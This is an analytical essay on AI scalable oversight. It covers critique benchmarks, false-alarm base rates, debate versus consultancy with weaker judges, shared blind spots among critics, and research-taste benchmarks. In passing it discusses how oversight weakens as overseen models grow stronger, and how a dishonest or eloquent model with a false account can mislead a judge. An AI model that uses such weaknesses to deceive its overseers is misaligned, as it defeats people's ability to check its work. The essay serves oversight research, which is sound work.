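A critique score describes only the critic, even after experts have corrected it. In oversight, the critique goes to an *overseer*, a person or model that has to decide whether to accept an answer and may be less capable than the model that wrote it. The inference from a good benchmark score to better oversight rests on four claims:

- *Detection*: the critic finds real errors and raises few false alarms.
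- *Persuasion*: its critiques convince the overseer when they are right and fail to convince when they are wrong.
- *Better judgment*: the overseer makes more correct decisions with the critiques than without them.
- *Durability*: the critiques still help as the answering model improves.

Multimodal critique benchmarks test detection directly, though mostly on answers by small models. Their evidence on persuasion is indirect, because a grader who sees a reference critique or a human explanation is in a much better position than an overseer. MM-CRITIC and VISCO leave judgment untested because neither compares an overseer's decisions with and without the critiques, and they leave durability untested because both use a fixed set of answering models. VISCO's correction test does give critiques to another model, but that model writes a new answer instead of judging the old one.

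### When errors are rare

Detection scores usually come from test sets with many wrong answers. In VISCO, 31 percent of the final answers are wrong. A model in everyday use may be wrong much less often, and then most of the answers that even a good critic flags can be correct.

Suppose a critic catches 90 percent of wrong answers and wrongly flags 10 percent of correct ones. If a model writes 10,000 answers and 2 percent of them, or 200, are wrong, the critic flags 180 of the wrong answers and 980 of the 9,800 correct ones. Only 180 of the 1,160 flagged answers, or about 16 percent, are wrong.

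If *w* is the share of answers that are wrong, *t* the share of wrong answers that the critic catches, and *f* the share of sound answers that it flags, then the share of alarms that are right is

*wt* / (*wt* + (1 − *w*)*f*).

The table applies the formula to the same critic.

| Answers that are wrong | Alarms per 10,000 answers | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 90% |
| 20% | 2,600 | 69% |
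| 2% | 1,160 | 16% |
| 0.2% | 1,016 | 2% |

The critic's accuracy is 90 percent in every row, the same as o4-mini's critique accuracy in MM-CRITIC. An overseer therefore cannot judge from accuracy alone how far to trust an alarm.

When errors are rare, the reliability of a critic's alarms depends mostly on its false-alarm rate, and catching more errors would barely help. If 2 percent of answers were wrong, a critic that caught all of them would still be right in only 17 percent of its alarms without a lower false-alarm rate. If it flagged only 1.8 percent of sound answers, about half its alarms would be right.

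A critic that is right in 16 percent of its alarms can still save work. An overseer who checked every alarm would read 1,160 answers instead of 10,000 and see 90 percent of the errors. But the overseer also has to recognise which alarms are right. If they accept 90 percent of the right alarms and 20 percent of the false ones, they will reject 162 wrong answers and 196 correct ones, so more than half of their rejections will be mistakes. That share would be higher if the critic argued convincingly for its false alarms.

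### Early experiments with human overseers

The first experiments on whether critique improves judgment used people as overseers. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues found that model-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries. In 2024, McAleese and colleagues found that OpenAI's CriticGPT helped people find bugs in code. These critics are far behind current models, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. CriticGPT's tendency to report nonexistent bugs is still a useful warning, because in code with few bugs, such false alarms would outnumber the real bugs it found.

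Saunders and colleagues also found that larger models write answers that are harder to critique, but are better critics themselves. Whether critique keeps working as models improve depends on which effect is stronger. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) cites this finding as a reason to expect strong critics to notice things that weaker judges miss, and tests whether the judges can benefit from what the critics notice.

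### A debate about a picture the judge cannot see

In a *debate*, two models argue for different answers and a judge decides between them. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this in 2018 as a way for a weaker judge to supervise stronger models. The judge may not know the answer, but each debater has a reason to point out the other's mistakes. Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which one model argues for its answer without an opponent.

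In *Debating for Better Reasoning*, Adhikari and Lapata (2025) had models debate questions about pictures in front of a judge that could read only text. The debaters were LLaVA-OneVision, Qwen2.5-VL and two versions of Molmo, all open-weight models with about 7 billion parameters. The judge was a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters that had learned to reason from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. The questions came from three benchmarks: MME (yes-or-no questions about perception and simple reasoning), MMMU (college-level questions) and MathVista (mathematical questions).

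The procedure has four steps:

1. Two models answer the same question. They debate only if their answers differ.
2. Each model describes the picture in detail and argues for its own answer. There are two rounds, so each can respond to the other's earlier arguments.
3. The judge lists the claims each side relies on and rates them for relevance, plausibility and detail. It keeps only the claims with top ratings.
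4. The judge checks whether these claims fit the same side's description of the picture, then picks an answer. On multiple-choice questions, it can reject both.

Some earlier experiments assigned each debater a side. Here, every model defends the answer it gave, so no model has to argue for an answer it rejected.

The table gives the percent accuracy on the disputed questions. The first column of figures is for the model's own answers, and the other two are for the judge's choices.

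| Model | Own answers | Judge after debate | Judge after consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 55.0 | 60.5 | 59.9 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 45.2 | 58.6 | 55.3 |
| Molmo-D | 37.7 | 58.7 | 51.7 |
| Molmo-O | 30.7 | 59.3 | 46.5 |

The rise from 30.7 to 59.3 percent for Molmo-O, the weakest model, is less impressive than it looks because the two figures measure different things. The first is Molmo-O's own accuracy, and the second is the share of its debates in which the judge chose correctly. Each of its opponents was more accurate on all three benchmarks, so a judge that always sided with the opponent would also have beaten 30.7 percent.

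A stricter test is to compare the real judge with one that always sides with Qwen2.5-VL, the strongest model. That rule requires knowing in advance which model is best, and it would be right 55.0 percent of the time, compared with 60.5 percent for the real judge. But consultancy reached 59.9 percent, so adding an opponent made almost no difference for Qwen.

Some of the gain may also come from the judge's own knowledge. It has more than four times as many parameters as any debater, and it helped considerably on MMMU, where all four debaters did badly. It may have solved some of the college-level questions from the descriptions alone. Giving the judge the two descriptions without the arguments would show how much the debate contributed.

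Debate did not help every pair of models. It lowered accuracy when one model was much better than the other, as with Qwen and Molmo-O on MME. This is probably because the stronger model is usually right, so a judge that sometimes sides with the weaker one introduces more errors than it corrects.

The clearest advantage of debate was that a model's win rate was roughly in line with how often it was right. In consultancy, all the models except Qwen convinced the judge much more often than they were right. Having an opponent seems to protect the judge from one-sided explanations that make judges accept wrong answers.

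A judge that cannot see the picture can only check whether each side's account is consistent. If a debater describes an object that isn't there and argues consistently from that description, the account passes the check, and the judge has only the opponent's word against it. Adhikari and Lapata acknowledge that an eloquent model with a false description can mislead the judge.

They also trained models on the judge's reasoning, without any human labels, and tested them on a benchmark left out of training. For the older model LLaVA-1.5, average accuracy rose from 45.3 to 52.1 percent after training on reasoning from debates, but fell to 43.4 percent with reasoning from consultancy. LLaVA-OneVision improved from 63.2 to 67.5 percent with debates and to 65.0 percent with consultancy. The larger judge wrote the reasoning in both cases, and consultancy supplied about twice as many examples, so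 neither the judge's size nor the amount of data explains the advantage of debate.

### A weaker judge that can see the whole problem

The judge in the picture debates lacked information. A human overseer can usually look at the picture but may find the problem too hard. Text-only experiments suggest that debate helps less when the judge already has the information. Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that debate helped judges who could not see the passage under discussion, while Kenton and colleagues found weak effects or none when the judge could see everything.

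Elasky and colleagues studied this harder case with 976 competitive programming problems and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, all of which a program can mark. In the puzzles, the solver has to work out a rule from example grids and apply it to a new one. A model wrote a solution. The same model, acting as critic, agreed or disagreed with it, and both roles then argued their case. A weaker judge saw the problem, the solution and the arguments, and decided whether the solution was right. In the comparison, the judge saw only the solver's defence of its own solution.

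The table shows how many points of macro-F1 the judge gained from the critic. The researchers also reviewed transcripts to see whether the judge had worked through the claims itself. The last two columns give the share of reviewed correct verdicts in which the judge had done so.

| Solver and critic | Judge | Solver's solo success | Judge's solo success | Gain | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
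|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 74% | 65% | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 63% | 13% | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 29% | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 68% | 59% | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65% | 52% | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Three judges clearly benefited, but the gains for the other two could have been due to chance. The first gain fell to 7.3 points with simpler instructions, so it depends partly on the prompt.

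Where the critic helped, it mainly stopped the judges from accepting wrong solutions. The share they accepted fell by 7 to 10 points, and they rejected right solutions about as often as before. This matters if developers use the verdicts as rewards in training, because rewarding a wrong solution reinforces flawed reasoning, while failing to reward a right one only withholds a useful signal. Elasky and colleagues did not train any models on these rewards, so they show that a critic can improve the verdicts, but not that it improves the trained model.

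The difference in problem-solving ability between critic and judge does not explain which judges benefited. The critics Qwen3.5-122B and gpt-oss-120B each solved about 9 percentage points more problems than their judges, yet only the Qwen judge gained from the critic. Elasky and colleagues identify two conditions that fit the results. The critic has to be better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge has to check the critic's claims. With a critic present, gpt-oss-20B mostly stopped checking and summarised the disagreement instead.

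Both conditions held in the three successful pairings and neither held in the other two, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. Five pairings are also too few to establish a general rule.

In the successful pairings, the judge's macro-F1 ended up within 3 points of the critic's, so the judge had caught up with the critic but was not clearly better. Someone who trusted the critic could have used its verdicts directly and done about as well. A weaker judge is worth adding mainly when the critic might be mistaken or dishonest, and the experiment did not include a deliberately misleading critic.

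Judges did as well with only the critic's opening statement as with the whole debate, and the verdicts in the two settings matched 94 to 99 percent of the time. On the programming problems, adding a second model to defend its own solution did not reliably help either. The improvement came from a single independent critique, which is also what critics write in MM-CRITIC and VISCO.

These benchmarks could therefore be used to predict whether a critic will help, if their builders also reported how accurate the intended overseer is without it. In MM-CRITIC, GPT-4o has a critique accuracy of 0.830. Its critiques might help a judge like Gemma-3-4B, which scores 0.546, but would probably do little for Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which scores 0.834. A builder could test this by comparing Gemma-3-4B's verdicts with and without the critiques.

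### Whether checking stays easier than producing

One reason to hope AI critique will work is that checking an answer may be easier than producing one. Elasky and colleagues found this for every model they used as both solver and critic. These models solved 60 to 74 percent of the problems but judged 76 to 91 percent of solutions correctly. A model that approved all its own solutions would be right only as often as it solved the problems, so the higher figures reflect real checking.

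Most models in RealCritic did better when they solved problems directly than when they critiqued a supplied solution, but the critique task also required them to repair that solution. Finding one input on which a program fails can be much easier than writing a program that works on every input.

Even if checking remains easier than producing for any one model, a much weaker overseer may still be unable to check the answer. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels and colleagues, 2025) examined this problem using four games: debate, the deception game Mafia, finding a backdoor hidden in code, and wargames. It measured the gap between the overseer and the overseen system in Elo points, which are used to rate chess players. According to Elasky and colleagues, oversight succeeded most often in debate for a given gap, but success fell in all four games as the overseen system became stronger.

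The two largest gaps in Elasky and colleagues' own table seem to contradict this, because Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.5 gained about 15 points despite being far weaker than their debaters, but their critics were as strong as the solvers. A strong critic can contribute more when the gap is wide, provided the judge can still follow and check the critique. The gap may eventually become too wide for that, and these experiments do not show where.

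To test whether critique remains useful as models improve, a benchmark could keep the critic and the overseer fixed while using answers from increasingly strong models. If the critic catches fewer of the stronger models' errors, as judges did with text-only problems, its score on today's models will overstate its value for later ones. A second version would upgrade the critic along with the answering model, as developers probably would.

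### Critics with the same blind spots

Developers could try to reduce false alarms by adding a second critic and counting only the answers that both flag. Suppose two critics each catch 90 percent of wrong answers and flag 10 percent of sound ones, and their mistakes are unrelated. In the earlier example with 200 wrong answers in 10,000, both critics would flag 162 wrong answers and 98 sound ones. About 62 percent of the answers flagged by both would be wrong, compared with 16 percent of those flagged by one critic alone. If the second critic makes exactly the same mistakes as the first, the figure stays at 16 percent.

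Real models fall somewhere between these extremes. The published figures from Adhikari and Lapata allow a rough estimate for MME, where a question has only two possible answers, so two models that are both wrong must agree. The four models answered 2,374 questions, which gives 14,244 comparisons between pairs of models. The models disagreed in about 4,060 of these, or 28.5 percent. Their average error rate was 24.8 percent, so the error rates of the two models in a pair add up to 49.6 percent on average. When the models disagree, exactly one of them is wrong, and when they share an error, both are. The share of questions on which both are wrong is therefore

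(49.6 − 28.5) / 2 ≈ 10.5 percent.

If the models' mistakes were unrelated, both models in a pair would be wrong on only about 6 percent of questions. In a typical pair, one model was also wrong on about two-fifths of the questions the other got wrong.

Adhikari and Lapata held debates only when two models disagreed, so the judge never saw these shared errors, and even a perfect judge could not have corrected them. The estimate does not show that similar training caused the errors, since some questions may be hard or badly worded enough to mislead any model. Either way, agreement between two models gives an overseer weaker evidence than it seems to.

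Elasky and colleagues' experiment is a harder test of this problem because the critic and the solver are the same model. The judges gained from the critiques, so a model can evidently catch some of its own mistakes when it reads a solution as a critic. But when the critics were wrong, they mostly approved wrong solutions instead of objecting to right ones, especially on the ARC puzzles. A critic that shares the solver's misunderstanding of a puzzle would tend to make this kind of error.

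A benchmark builder could measure blind spots by having every critic answer the benchmark's questions itself, in a separate request. The builder could then compare how often each critic catches wrong answers to questions it got right and to questions it got wrong. A much higher rate on the questions it got right would mean that the critic mostly catches mistakes it would not make. The results would be most useful if reported separately for answers by the critic itself, by related models and by unrelated ones. MM-CRITIC would allow a small version of this test, since three of its answering models are also critics.

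### Work that experts find hard to judge

All these experiments depend on questions with known answers. Oversight matters most for questions without an answer key, where experts often disagree. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) studies one such case, choosing the better of two proposals for AI safety research. The researchers cannot show which proposal is better, so they use an experienced researcher's preference as the label.

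To build the benchmark, Baig and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals in response to 45 questions. They recruited ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience. Four of them scored each proposal from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

Before discussion, the researchers' preferences matched those of colleagues outside their discussion pair only 53 percent of the time, barely more than chance. Discussion alone did not help, and overall agreement was 49 percent after it. Agreement reached 68 percent among preferences that researchers held with strong confidence after the discussion. Many disagreements came from real differences of opinion, such as whether a technique would generalise, but in 17 percent of cases someone had misread the proposal.

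The final benchmark has 92 pairs. In each, one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals and scored them at least two points apart. Other researchers' scores favoured the same proposal an estimated 77 percent of the time. This selection makes the labels more reliable but removes the close decisions that researchers often have to make.

The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the labels 60 percent of the time. With 92 pairs, the 95 percent interval runs from about 50 to 70 percent, even before accounting for the pairs' reuse of the same 50 proposals. Picking the best of many models also exaggerates the result. If all 19 were guessing independently, the highest score would average about 60 percent. Some evidence suggests Fable was doing more than guessing, because its score rose from 48 to 60 percent with more reasoning, and from 46 to 58 percent when it scored the proposals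 one at a time.

The other 18 models, including Claude Opus 5, which came out after Fable, all scored within two standard deviations of chance. Some of the models' mistakes also appear in other judging tests. Reversing the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, despite instructions in the rubric not to focus on this. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy on pairs that shared a question rose by 17 points, but there were only 18 such pairs.

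The test may also understate what both people and models can do. A reader commenting on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that neither had enough time or resources to form a considered opinion. The researchers had 90 minutes to score about 15 proposals and 60 more to discuss them, or about ten minutes per proposal. The reader also noted that Fable wrote little and could not search the web. With more time, the researchers might agree more often. The test would also be fairer to a critic, which could look for earlier work or run a small experiment before giving its verdict.

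Models do much better when the research produces a measurable result. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended problems in AI research. Each model designed its own experiments, and the same coding agent ran them all. The best human expert needed an estimated 2.3 times as much computation as the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, to reach the same score (95 percent interval 1.15 to 4.37).

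The two benchmarks are only weak evidence that models are better at producing research than at judging it, because TasteVal's models could see the results of each experiment and change course, while TASTE's models had to predict researchers' opinions of proposals that nobody had carried out. A model with better judgment than the researchers would also lose points on TASTE whenever it rightly disagreed with them. A more objective test would be to carry out a sample of the proposals and compare the results with what the researchers and the models had predicted.
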